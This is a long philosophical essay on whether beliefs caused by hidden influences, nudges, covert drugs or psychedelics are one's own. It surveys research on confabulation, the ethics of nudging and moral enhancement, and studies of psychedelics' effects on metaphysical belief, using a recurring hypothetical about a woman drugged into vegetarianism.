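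The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues tried to replicate the effect because the original study had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), the rates depended heavily on the method. In two studies, 20 and 16 per cent of participants admitted they had no reason. The rates rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted people who merely declared the act wrong. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2019) replies to Royzman, arguing that agreeing with a reason on a list is poor evidence that one's judgment rests on it. Someone whose judgment rests on a reason should mention it unprompted and apply it consistently to other cases, and few participants treated harm this way. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also found dumbfounded responses outside the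 West.

So dumbfounding seems to be real but less common than Haidt's students suggested. It is also the only result here about people who can't say why they believe something, and most of them knew they couldn't.

### How many beliefs would fail the requirement

Several philosophers conclude from such evidence that people know their own minds largely by interpretation. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that a person learns what she judges and decides through the same abilities she uses to understand other people's minds. She has more evidence about herself, such as inner speech and mental images, but she still has to interpret it. He counts confabulation as evidence for this view, because people who misinterpret themselves feel no less sure than people who interpret themselves correctly.

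Quassim Cassam contrasts real people with an imaginary species, *Homo philosophicus*, whose beliefs are always what their reasons require. His example is Oliver, who believes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job and can argue at length that the towers could not have fallen as the official reports say. Cassam thinks the real explanation is that Oliver is gullible and careless with evidence, which Oliver would not say about himself.

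John Doris, in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), discusses causes that a person would not accept as reasons if she knew about them, such as the position of the stockings. He argues that because people seldom know whether such a cause is at work, it is hard to be confident that anyone is acting on her reasons. He still thinks people can govern themselves, but concludes that self-government can't depend on accurate reflection. In his view it consists in expressing one's values, which people often do through conversations in which their accounts of themselves are not strictly true.

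If autonomy required people to know what causes and sustains each of their beliefs, many beliefs would not be autonomous. Nobody knows how many, because the experimenters did not sample beliefs at random and often looked for error. Morris and colleagues looked for accuracy and found a good deal of it. The harder problem for the requirement is that people can't tell by introspection which of their explanations are true. Johansson's participants sounded as sure of their false explanations as of their true ones, so even someone who met the requirement couldn't tell that she had.

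Goldberg's standard doesn't mention causes, and very few participants other than the dumbfounded ones would fail it. People who gave good arguments for government surveillance after the slip of paper came away would pass, even though they had opposed it a few minutes earlier. A standard for self-understanding should require more than being able to produce an argument, but less than knowing the causes of the belief.

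### Giving a reason as taking a stand

Defenders of rational agency reply that the experimenters misunderstand what people do when they give reasons. Suppose someone asks Nora why she thinks eating meat is wrong, and she says that animals suffer. On Moran's view, she is saying what she takes to count in favour of her belief, and so committing herself to it, rather than offering a theory about what happened in her brain. Psychologists can't refute her by finding a hidden cause, any more than they could refute a promise by explaining why she made it. Constantine Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* (2015) that people often correctly state the considerations they acted on without knowing why those considerations struck them as they did.

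This is a fair account of much ordinary talk about reasons, and it explains why nobody feels that Nora has dodged the question by talking about animals. But it is a better defence of some participants than of others. A man who says he likes the dark-haired woman for her hair may well like her hair now, whichever woman he chose a minute ago. A shopper who praises the finer knit of the right-hand stockings has also taken a stand, but on something false, because all four pairs had the same knit. Her reason therefore fails both as a defence and as a causal report.

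Someone may also sincerely stand by a reason that makes no difference to whether she keeps the belief. Haidt's students gave the danger of birth defects as their reason until the interviewer reminded them that Julie and Mark had used contraception, and then most of them condemned the pair as firmly as before. The commitment reply therefore doesn't show that such people believe *for* the reasons they give, and Moran's own account of transparency assumes that people do.

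### Whether confabulation can help

Lisa Bortolotti defends confabulation, up to a point. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2018) she grants that a shopper who praises the knit has made an ill-grounded claim, which may lead her to others. But the true explanation wasn't available to her, and Bortolotti thinks the false one does her some good. It lets her see herself as someone who chooses for reasons, and it gives other people something to discuss or dispute, which "I don't know" would not. With Ema Sullivan-Bissett, Bortolotti has also argued that participants in the experiments with swapped choices may be changing their minds, which is not a failure of self-knowledge. Some of the people Grassi tested do seem to have done this, since they said the two pictures were equally good.

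Bortolotti's point is strongest where the reasons can be checked. Suppose Nora, not knowing about the coffee, tells her parents that she gave up meat because cattle suffer on farms. They know how their own cattle live, and they can tell her where she is wrong. Her explanation misstates why she gave up meat, but by giving it she has given them a chance to correct her belief.

The benefit depends on what Nora does when her parents answer her. If she listens, and her confidence falls when they show that a claim was wrong, then her belief has come to depend partly on the reason she made up. If she moves on to another reason each time, as the dumbfounded students did, then giving reasons only makes her look open to argument, and she may wrongly believe that she is. Strandberg's results don't show which response is more common, since nobody challenged the participants' arguments during the week.

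A person can therefore defend a belief well while being badly wrong about what caused it, or while being unable to give it up. Most of these experiments test only whether people are right about the causes of their beliefs. The interviews about Julie and Mark come closest to testing whether people could revise a belief, but the interviewer disputed only a few reasons in a single sitting.

Nora can't settle the matter by asking herself whether she would change her mind if cattle turned out not to suffer, because people predict such things badly. Students who read Updike's scene with the messy crib were sure the description had moved them, and students who read it without the crib were just as sure it would have. Nora would learn more by finding out how cattle live and seeing what happens to her conviction. To discover an influence like the drug, she would probably need to look beyond herself.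 Nisbett and Wilson counted 52 people's choices of stockings to find the effect of position, which no single shopper could have found by introspection.

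## Changing other people's minds without argument

Suppose Nora learns that her vegetarian partner put the drug in her coffee. She will be furious, and most people would agree that her partner wronged her. If inducing a belief undermines rational agency, the wrong could be the damage to her agency. But people can also wrong each other without doing any damage. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) point out that in English law touching someone without consent can be a civil wrong or a crime, and they suggest that a legal right to mental integrity could have a similar structure. A stranger who strokes a sleeping passenger's hair wrongs her even if she never wakes. Perhaps Nora's partner likewise wronged her by interfering with her mind without her consent, even if the drug did no damage.

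### A right to form attitudes in light of reasons

Many philosophers and legal scholars accept a right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, William Ratoff asks why this right allows other people to argue with Nora but not to drug her. He answers that it is a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, which an argument gives her and a drug doesn't.

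On this account, a method's permissibility depends on whether it engages a person's rational faculties, regardless of whether it enters her body. Ratoff therefore groups subliminal messages and some *nudges* with forced neurosurgery. A nudge is a change to the setting of a choice that predictably affects what people choose without removing any option. Ratoff concludes that the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that seek to engage her reason.

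This fits Nora's complaint well. The way her partner caused the belief infringed the right, so it doesn't matter whether the belief is true or whether she could easily give it up. She also doesn't have to show that she reasons worse than before.

However, on this account many other acts are also wrong, such as playing music to put guests in a generous mood or advertising perfume by showing nothing but a beach. If Ratoff calls these infringements minor, then most of what makes forced neurosurgery terrible must come from something other than the lack of reasons, such as the injury to the body, or how much of the mind the surgeon alters and for how long. Ratoff thinks his conclusion fits people's moral intuitions. It does for the surgeon and the drugged coffee, but less clearly for the perfume advertisement.

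### A nudge towards one's own commitments

Enoch has a subtler account of what is wrong with nudging. His example is a man who keeps kosher but has trouble resisting bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to take food placed at eye level, so she puts the bacon somewhere else, and the man eats something else for lunch. He kept his sovereignty, because he had the final say and could have taken the bacon with no extra trouble. He also kept his non-alienation, because his lunch matched his deep commitments. Yet something still seems to be missing.

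Enoch holds that the man is fully autonomous only if his lunch matches his commitments *because* the choice was his. That would have been true if he had seen the bacon and resisted it, but the owner hid it. Enoch likens the nudged lunch to a lucky hit by Sosa's archer, which the archer's skill doesn't explain. To test for this connection, we can ask why the man didn't take the bacon. "It was his choice, and he keeps kosher" is a good answer if he resisted it himself, but if the owner hid it, a good answer has to mention that.

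Enoch admits that every choice has many causes. A kind word from a colleague that morning might have helped the man to resist, and there is no neutral place to put bacon. Enoch therefore thinks the connection depends on what a good explanation of the choice would include, and not only on what caused it. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer argues that a nudge is troubling because it makes the person's reasoning worse. Enoch doesn't need this claim. He thinks a husband who always raises holiday plans after a good dinner, when his wife is readier to compromise, may be offending against her autonomy even if that is when she reasons best.

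The diagnosis applies to the Nora who had cared about animals since childhood. Her new belief fits her commitments, but explaining why she holds it requires mentioning the coffee. The test needs care, though, because explaining the belief she got from her friend also requires mentioning him. The difference is that the friend influenced her belief through her own judgment that he is trustworthy.

Enoch leaves open which nudges are wrong. The man who keeps kosher might well thank the cafeteria owner, and it would be strange for him to feel about the owner as Nora does about her partner. So a severed connection shows that someone's autonomy fell short of an ideal, but it does not by itself show that anyone wronged them.

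### Whether a nudge can give a reason

Defenders of nudging often concede that nudges bypass reasoning, but reply that some influence always does. Levy rejects the concession in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). He argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, and that people respond to these nudges with capacities that exist for responding to such reasons. When a cafeteria puts salad in the most prominent place, customers tend to take this as an implicit recommendation, which it can be rational to follow. He even thinks that refusing to nudge can threaten people's autonomy by withholding good reasons from them.

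Douglas, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, doubts that customers recognise a prominently placed salad as a recommendation. He imagines someone who, whenever she finds a till receipt on the ground, assumes that somebody dropped it to recommend the shop. She is occasionally right, but she would have thought the same if the receipt had blown there. Likewise, customers seem to respond to the salad's prominence whether the staff put it there for the customers' health or to make restocking quicker. In a field experiment he cites, moving healthier food to a better position worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their purpose.

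Levy might reply that a nudge gives someone a reason if it affects her more when she really has that reason. Douglas responds by imagining a chilly prison cafeteria whose staff worry that the prisoners drink too little, so they spray a hormone into the air that makes people thirsty. They explain what they are doing, but the prisoners have nowhere else to eat. The spray works better on prisoners who are more dehydrated, and so have more reason to drink. By the standard Levy might adopt, the spray gives them a reason. Yet most people would deny that spraying prisoners treats them as rational agents. Douglas concludes that anyone who defends nudges in this way must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the spray or accept that some forced drugging treats people as rational agents.

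An influence therefore doesn't seem acceptable just because it tracks a person's reasons. A prisoner could agree that she needed water and still object that nobody asked her before drugging her. Nora's partner can't even claim that the drug in the coffee tracked her reasons, since it would have convinced her whether or not eating meat is wrong.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy argues that some nudges change beliefs through reasoning. He counts a process as part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, and he thinks weighing testimony by its source is such a process. On his view, a vet who wants cattle farmers to accept a true report about a disease could ask a respected farmer to present it. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy hadn't shown that such nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replies that Keeling shows at most that they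 may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways.

The vet's method is harmless if the farmer has read the report and would have refused to present a bad one, because his willingness to present it is then some evidence that it is true. If the farmer would read out anything for a fee, the vet is exploiting the audience's usually good habit of trust in a case where it is unreliable. Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* discusses a harder case, in which someone ignores evidence and another person steers him to the truth by triggering an automatic response, perhaps even a bias. The person who was steered ends up with a true belief but is no better at responding to evidence than before.

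### The freedom to fall

Nora's partner presumably thought the drug would make her a better person. Some philosophers hope that drugs will one day do this for many people. In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Douglas defends a voluntary version, in which a man takes a pill that weakens one of his emotions and so improves his motives. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu fear that more and more people will acquire the means to destroy life on Earth, and that education alone won't make humanity good enough to be safe. They have held that if safe and effective moral enhancement becomes available, it should be compulsory.

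Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects that people who couldn't choose badly would lose their freedom and, with it, the possibility of virtue. He quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also thinks drugs are the wrong treatment for many moral failings. He argues that racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, so education is the obvious remedy.

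Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a drug that makes them do what they think good more often takes away no freedom. It leaves them like the best people alive today, who also find some acts unthinkable. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines what people do, then no drug can work perfectly on free people, and they remain free.

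This is a good defence of drugs that help people do what they *already* think good. Such a drug would work as meditation did for Diane, who used it to bring her attitude into line with her own conclusion about free will. But Nora's drug changed what she thinks good, and the dilemma doesn't cover that. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) explains that enhancing sympathy means enabling people to feel more of it in response to reasons for it. A drug that made Nora feel sorry for cattle whatever she learned about them would not enhance her sympathy in this sense.

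Persson and Savulescu's best-known thought experiment is the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind, without the person noticing, only when he is about to commit an atrocity such as murder or torture. They don't call this moral enhancement, since it removes the ability to commit atrocities but leaves motives as they were. They argue that people whose minds the machine never changes still act freely and deserve credit for acting well, because it played no part in their decisions. They accept that its interference is bad in itself, but think that preventing an atrocity outweighs this.

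That seems right about murder. Nora's partner might say the same about slaughter, but the comparison assumes that killing cattle is gravely wrong, and the drug prevented Nora from considering for herself whether it is.

### Influences one can resist

Huang argues in *Moral Enhancement, Self-Governance, and Resistance* that Harris is right to worry about moral enhancement but wrong about why. If moral agency required the freedom to choose badly, a good upbringing would threaten it too, because it stops people from seeing cheating as an option. Someone who can add doesn't see 11 as a possible answer to "5 + 7", and is no less free for that. Confucius reportedly said that after seventy he could follow his heart's desires without doing wrong, and it would be absurd to deny that he was a moral agent.

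Huang argues that people need *freedom of resistance*, the ability to examine the influences that shape their will and decide whether to accept them. Huang imagines Andy, who is so keen on psychology that he allows every laboratory in his city to experiment on him without telling him. One group gives him a substance that makes him more altruistic, and he believes his kindness comes from his own deliberation. Huang doubts that Andy is the author of his kind choices, since Andy can't tell which of them come from the substance. A lack of consent can't explain this, because Andy consented in advance.

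Moral education usually leaves room for resistance. Pupils have to think about what they hear, and they often find it unconvincing. Huang notes that some North Koreans defect despite years of propaganda.

But a good argument can also be irresistible. In a comment accompanying Schermer and Focquaert (2015) in *Moral Enhancement*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw describes someone who believes that an action is both profitable and morally good. An argument convinces her that it is wrong. She would love to reject this conclusion but can't, yet nobody would say that she has lost her autonomy. According to Shaw, this is because she could still have rejected the conclusion if she had found the grounds for it unpersuasive. This is the kind of resistance that matters for belief, and Nora lacked it on the night of the drug.

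Focquaert and Schermer had contrasted *direct* interventions, which act on the brain, with *indirect* ones such as therapy, which act through a person's thoughts. Shaw objected to some of the differences they drew, arguing that direct interventions need not be sudden and indirect ones need not be gradual. A drug might strengthen someone's empathy a little with each weekly injection, while one talk by the victim of a road accident might reform a reckless driver at once. Schermer and Focquaert reply that the important difference is whether the person takes an active part in the change. Subliminal messages are indirect, but the person takes no active part, so they are as suspect as a drug.

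They add that moral beliefs can and should change through moral reasoning, but nobody becomes more empathic or better at controlling her temper simply by accepting an argument. A person can decide for good reasons to change in these ways, and then practise or perhaps take a drug. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly favours drugs that assist moral improvement over pills that produce it on their own, because a person who uses a drug as an aid still has to engage with moral reasons.

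### Keeping the dose secret

Crutchfield argues in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the authorities should administer it secretly. Most people, by contrast, would think that Nora's partner made matters worse by saying nothing. Crutchfield's argument about autonomy assumes that a person's thoughts are autonomous only if they are independent of outside influence and authentic to her. The same drug affects her independence equally whether or not she knows about it. But if she doesn't know, she is more likely to accept her new attitudes as her own, so Crutchfield thinks secrecy does less damage to their authenticity.

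Alexander Zambrano objects that people who know about the drug can fight its effects, and then embrace or reject their new beliefs. Crutchfield replies that if people could do this, open enhancement wouldn't work, so a fair comparison has to assume that they can't. He adds that knowing about an influence often doesn't remove it. For example, two identical grey squares, one on a dark background and one on a light background, still look different after someone has explained the illusion.

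The example of the squares works against him when the subject is belief. A viewer who knows about the illusion still *sees* two shades of grey but no longer *believes* there are two. Telling Nora about the coffee might likewise leave her feeling that steak is disgusting while giving her good reason to doubt that eating it is wrong. If the drug works only when she doesn't know about it, that is because she lacks the information that would lead her to reconsider.

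Zambrano also asked about an evil genius who secretly makes people morally worse. Surely their new desires wouldn't be their own. Crutchfield accepts that the genius doesn't reduce authenticity either, because every mental state has outside causes. A display of watermelons at the front of a shop, he says, also makes people want watermelon. But the display gives shoppers something to consider, whereas the genius gives his victims nothing. The objection to induced beliefs was never that they have outside causes. And if a belief is authentic whenever it *seems* to be one's own, a skilled enough manipulator doesn't harm anyone's authenticity.

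Crutchfield's second defence is that compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, like quarantine. Zambrano thinks such measures may restrict liberty only when the harm is specific, its mechanism is known and the threat is imminent. Crutchfield replies that these conditions would rule out tobacco taxes and fluoridated water. He is probably right that they are too strict. But smokers know about the tax and can campaign against it, which people can't do with a drug they have never heard of.

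### A covert dose and a brain injury

Suppose Nora's partner had not drugged her, and she had instead fallen off a ladder, hit her head, and woken up with the same conviction about meat, held just as firmly. Her agency would have suffered equally, since her reasons played no part in either change. But the damage to her agency cannot be all that was wrong with what her partner did, because she can resent her partner for the drugging, whereas she could only regret the fall.

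Some philosophers think that whether a person's new attitude is her own can depend on whether someone else controlled the change. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, distinguishes theories on which any process that bypasses a person's control, including an illness, can make her desires inauthentic from theories on which only another person's control can. Persson and Savulescu argue that women are by nature more altruistic than men but no less free, so a drug that made men more altruistic wouldn't reduce their freedom. A critic who holds the second kind of theory can reply that nature doesn't control women, but whoever gave men the drug would be controlling them.

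Shaw handles such cases more simply. A woman whose hormone levels fall naturally may lose her taste for risk without losing any autonomy, but someone who secretly lowers them to manipulate her fails to *respect* her as an autonomous agent. Shaw's account leaves open how much control she has lost, and it allows that accidents can reduce people's control too. Huang describes a former Tasmanian politician who committed sexual offences after his Parkinson's medication made him hypersexual, though nobody had meant to manipulate him. The court eventually suspended his prison sentence, apparently because the drug had reduced his ability to reflect on what he was doing.

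Whether a person's agency was damaged is therefore a separate question from whether someone wronged her. Suppose that after Nora's fall, which damaged her agency but did not wrong her, her father slips her a drug that restores her old opinion of meat. The drug may do no further damage to her agency, and it may even give her back a belief she had tested for years. Her father still wronged her, and she could complain that he had no business deciding for her.

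Pugh discusses two explanations of this kind of wrong. Michael Hauskeller, drawing on Jürgen Habermas, argues that people who engineer each other's feelings may stop seeing one another as free, equal and guided by reasons. Robert Sparrow appeals to domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. This describes part of Nora's situation, since a partner who has drugged her once could do it again, and she now has to wonder whether each cup of coffee is drugged.

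Pugh thinks influences that people already accept pose a problem for such explanations. After studies suggested that a certain shade of pink calms people, a naval prison painted its holding cells that colour, and violent confrontations became less common. If freedom from other people's control is valuable enough to rule out drugs that would prevent serious violence, the pink paint looks like a grave violation too. If that freedom is less valuable, preventing violence may sometimes justify the drugs.

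It seems better to accept that this wrong comes in degrees and that other considerations can outweigh it. Painting a cell is a mild and visible influence, whereas Nora's partner, whom she trusted to make her coffee, secretly settled a moral question for her.

### Why argument needs no permission

Argument also changes people's beliefs without their prior consent. People don't ask permission before pointing out that a plan would hurt someone, although the listener may wish she hadn't been told. If others need Nora's consent to change her mind with a drug, it may seem odd that they don't need it to change her mind with an argument.

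Shaw answers that an argument works only if the listener finds it persuasive by her own standards, so Nora already has the control over an argument that consent would give her over a drug. Her control over an argument is also better, because she judges the claim itself, while consenting to a drug only means deciding whether to let the change happen. Asking her permission first would often be impossible anyway, since she would have to hear the argument to decide whether it deserved to change her mind, and by then it would already have persuaded her or failed to.

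According to Pugh, Habermas adds that in genuine discussion each side makes claims that the other can accept or contest. Nora's friend might say that cattle suffer, and she might tell him something about her parents' farm that changes his mind. By using the drug, her partner avoided the risk of being persuaded, but also gave up the chance to learn from Nora, who knew more about cattle than either her partner or the friend.

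This reason for exempting argument from the need for consent doesn't cover forging evidence or relying on a rhyme to make a weak claim sound true. It also doesn't oblige anyone to listen. In another of Douglas's prison examples, the cafeteria staff greet each prisoner with a good reason to choose the healthy food. He thinks this treats the prisoners as rational even though they can't avoid hearing it. A prisoner might still ask to eat in peace, but she would be objecting to the intrusion, not to its effect on her mind.

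George Tsai, whom Douglas cites, argues that even giving someone good reasons is paternalistic when the speaker acts from a low opinion of the listener's judgment, conveys that opinion, and deprives the listener of the chance to weigh the matter on their own terms. Suppose Nora's partner had never touched the coffee, but recited accurate facts about slaughterhouses every time Nora opened a menu. Nora might end up reasoning about meat better than ever, and she could still fairly ask her partner to stop.

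## Drugs and brain stimulation that change what people believe

No known drug makes people think that eating meat is wrong, so nobody has been through the same thing as Nora. The nearest real cases are treatments that act on the brain for some other purpose and also change a patient's outlook. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) mentions a lasting switch to a vegetarian diet after treatment for depression with psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms.

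Psilocybin is a psychedelic, like LSD and DMT (a drug in the Amazonian brew ayahuasca). People who take these drugs often say they have learned something about the nature of reality, and researchers have studied their beliefs more closely than the beliefs of people who receive other treatments.

### Conversions remembered and conversions measured

Alan Davis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,561 people online about their most memorable encounter with another being after inhaling DMT. More than half of those who said they had been atheists before the encounter no longer identified as atheists. Griffiths, Hurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"*, ran a similar survey about meeting God. Its respondents included 606 DMT users, and most of the respondents who had been atheists also changed their minds. Both surveys covered only people who reported an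 encounter, so they left out atheists who took DMT and had none.

For *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, Nayak and Griffiths (2022) asked 1,606 people who said a psychedelic had changed their beliefs to rate from memory what they had thought before and after. The share who thought insects were conscious rose from 33 to 57 per cent. But when Nayak's group later questioned people before they took psilocybin, their ratings were higher than the "before" ratings in the earlier survey, while the ratings afterwards were similar in both studies. People may remember having been more sceptical than they were, or sceptics whose beliefs changed dramatically may be more willing to answer surveys.

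Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, avoided the memory problem by recruiting people who were planning to take a psychedelic at a ceremony or with a guide. At the start, 866 people answered questions about reality and the mind. Nine of the questions formed a scale that ran from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, towards belief in other realms, a mind separate from the body or consciousness in all things. On average, the 122 people who could be followed throughout had moved away from physicalism after four weeks and further away after six months. The effect sizes, which are the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes (a measure of how much they varied), were 0.33 and 0.46. Among the 53 people who had never taken a psychedelic before, they were 0.53 and 0.73.

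The same team used a shorter version of the scale in a depression trial. Thirty patients had two full doses of psilocybin, and 29 took the antidepressant escitalopram every day for six weeks. The psilocybin group moved away from physicalism, with an effect size of 0.45. The escitalopram group moved by 0.2, which could easily be chance. The difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Patients can also usually tell when they have taken a strong psychedelic, so those who expected it to give them a spiritual experience probably knew they had received it.

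In *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) found almost no conversions. They recruited people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory, using an advertisement that did not mention beliefs. Of the 7,989 people who responded at the start, 657 still responded two to three months after taking the drug. Among those 657, atheists made up 24.4 per cent before and 25.4 per cent after, and believers 46.1 and 46.6 per cent. Agreement with materialism, dualism (that mind and matter are separate) and idealism (that everything derives from mind) hardly changed. Participants became somewhat more willing to attribute consciousness to animals, plants and fungi, with the largest increase for insects.

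Several differences between the surveys might explain their conflicting results. Only 13 or 14 per cent of Nayak's participants were taking a psychedelic for the first time, compared with 43 per cent of Timmermann's, and newcomers changed most in Timmermann's study. In a side analysis, Nayak's newcomers also became less materialist, although slightly more of them called themselves atheists. Few of Nayak's participants took the drug at a ceremony. Timmermann's scale includes belief in other realms that a person can visit, and a vivid trip can seem like such a visit. Neither survey had a comparison group, and most people who started each one dropped out.

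A placebo-controlled trial had similar results. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed data on 89 healthy volunteers who had received 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg of psilocybin or a placebo. Twelve weeks later the groups did not differ in religiousness. Both psilocybin groups said they had become more spiritual, by about 0.4 points more than the placebo group on a scale from −2 to +2, and more concerned for others. But the questionnaire asked how much they thought they had changed, and the groups did not differ on tests of empathy and social responsibility taken before and after the drug. Either those tests missed a real change, or the volunteers were describing what they believed psilocybin does to people.

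Dolan (2025), in *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study*, reports on two large British birth cohorts and a survey in Britain and the United States. Psychedelic users were more likely to have left a religion, but their spirituality and religiosity didn't change over time. So psychedelics don't regularly convert users. They produce modest shifts at most, more often in people new to them and perhaps in people who take them with a group.

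### Whether the experience is a reason

Nora's drug gave her only a conviction, whereas a psychedelic first produces hours of vivid experience. Experience is often a good reason for belief, as when someone believes it is raining because they see rain. If a person believes in a universal mind because they seemed to meet one, it isn't obvious that their belief lacks reasons.

Kähönen (2023), in *Psychedelic unselfing*, defends a similar view about values. Kähönen starts from Iris Murdoch's observation that people see the world through a "falsifying veil" of anxious self-concern. They notice what matters to their own plans and notice less of everything else. Psychedelics often weaken the sense of self, and Kähönen argues that this frees attention for other people, animals and nature, giving a person better access to values she was overlooking. The resulting change would then have some justification,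 because it comes from seeing more.

This works like the drug that calmed Nora's anger and let her think about farm animals for the first time. But it is a better defence of some changes than of others. Someone who stops worrying about her career may notice that her brother is lonely and can confirm this by talking to him, but she has no similar way to confirm that the universe is conscious. The survey by Nayak's group also gives some reason to doubt that psilocybin makes people more discerning. On a scale from −3 to +3, agreement that insects can be conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and agreement that objects such as rocks can be conscious rose from −1.19 to −0.90. There are serious scientific arguments about insect consciousness and hardly any about rocks. Because agreement rose for both, psilocybin seems more likely to make people generally inclined to see minds than better at detecting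 them.

The experiences also come with a strong feeling of truth, which may be misleading. According to *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, what people perceive in this state often seems "more real" than ordinary life. In *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*, McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues (2024) draw on laboratory work in which people had sudden insights that were false. They propose that psychedelics can produce false insights, and with them false beliefs, in a similar way. If they are right, learning that a revelation came during a trip undercuts it, much as learning that a wall is lit by red lights undercuts the belief that the wall is red. A believer might reply that the drug reveals truths people can't normally perceive, but to support this she would need some check other than the feeling of truth.

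On another view, these changes in belief depend largely on other people and on what the person already expected. In *Do psychedelics change beliefs?*, McGovern, Leptourgos and colleagues (2022) argue that the drugs change how far feelings and other people's suggestions shape what someone concludes, rather than implanting new beliefs, and that prior expectations affect both the trip and its after-effects. Timmermann's survey fits this. People who felt emotionally in step with the others at their ceremony moved further from physicalism, and the strength of this link depended on how prone they were to conform to their peers. However, the researchers didn't measure what the organisers or other guests believed, so it is unclear whether participants moved towards the views around them.

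Even if suggestion causes most of the change in belief, the person need not be passive. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, a study of ritual use, rejects comparisons with brainwashing because participants remain ambivalent and keep reflecting on what they are told. This makes a psychedelic ceremony more like persuasion by a friend than like the drug in Nora's coffee, though the participant is in a poor state to judge what she hears. Accepting a shaman's cosmology at the height of an ayahuasca trip seems no better than approving a belief while very drunk, which Carter thinks doesn't make the belief one's own. It matters more whether she still finds the cosmology credible a month later, and why.

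### The comforting delusion objection

The journalist Michael Pollan asked whether psychedelic therapy merely gives comforting delusions to sick and dying people. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), Chris Letheby develops this worry as the *comforting delusion objection*. According to this objection, patients feel better because they come to believe in something like a cosmic mind, and since such beliefs are probably false, the therapy helps them by misleading them.

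Letheby argues that psychedelic therapy works mainly by loosening a patient's habitual picture of herself, not by leading her to believe in a cosmic mind. He accepts for the sake of argument that no such mind exists. A depressed woman who has taken her worthlessness for a fact finds that she can experience herself differently. She has learned something true about her own mind, whatever she concludes about the universe.

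Some findings support Letheby. Nayak's group had already reported lasting improvements in mental health from the same survey in which metaphysical beliefs hardly changed. Kerr-Gaffney's volunteers said they accepted themselves more, though they were no more religious. *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, a small preliminary study, reports that people were less confident in their negative beliefs about themselves four weeks after 25 mg of psilocybin, but not after 1 mg.

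Others point the opposite way. In Timmermann's survey, people who moved further from physicalism also tended to gain more in well-being, and among depressed patients who improved, those on psilocybin had changed their metaphysical beliefs more than those on escitalopram. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* (Jylkkä, Krabbe and Jern, 2024) analysed an online survey of 629 people who had taken a psychedelic. More frequent users agreed more with a group of "idealist" statements, and people who agreed with these reported greater well-being. The indirect link from use to well-being through idealism was tiny, at 0.019 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. Everyone answered only once, so greater well-being may instead make people more likely to accept idealism, or idealism may make them more likely to take psychedelics.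 The idealist statements also included "Love is the fundamental nature of reality" and two claims that sound more like dualism, so the scale may measure a vague spirituality.

The benefit may also come from neither new beliefs nor the disruption of old ones. In *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for*, Blaise (2026) questions accounts of the therapy that treat belief disruption as the main cause and leave out feeling.

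On balance, the evidence favours Letheby's view that patients can improve without acquiring a new metaphysics. But his view concerns how the therapy works, and some people do come away with new metaphysical beliefs. According to Jylkkä and colleagues, Letheby thinks false beliefs are a problem even when they make someone happier. Jylkkä and colleagues regard metaphysical beliefs as more innocent than belief in, say, telepathy, since several metaphysical theories fit the scientific facts and choosing between them is partly a matter of taste. This makes it harder to accuse the believer of a mistake, but also harder to test the belief. Someone who wanted to make such a belief her own would have less to go on than Nora, who can visit a farm.

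### Explaining, revising and endorsing a belief after a trip

Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating groundlessness*, interviewed 26 people about *ontological shock*, the disorientation that follows when an experience upsets someone's basic picture of reality. They chose them from 608 people who had reported lasting difficulties after psychedelics, so the interviews don't show how common ontological shock is. Eight of the 26 had moved from materialism or atheism to a spiritual outlook. One participant, Adrienne, was an atheist who eventually became a Buddhist nun.

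They could usually name the drug that had caused their experience, but knowing this didn't satisfy them. Twelve of them couldn't stop trying to work out what the experience had meant. Fred, who had thought about the world in scientific terms, said he had no spiritual framework for understanding his. This complicates Leuenberger's suggestion that a change keeps more of its meaning when an experience comes with it, since these people seemed to have more meaning than they could handle.

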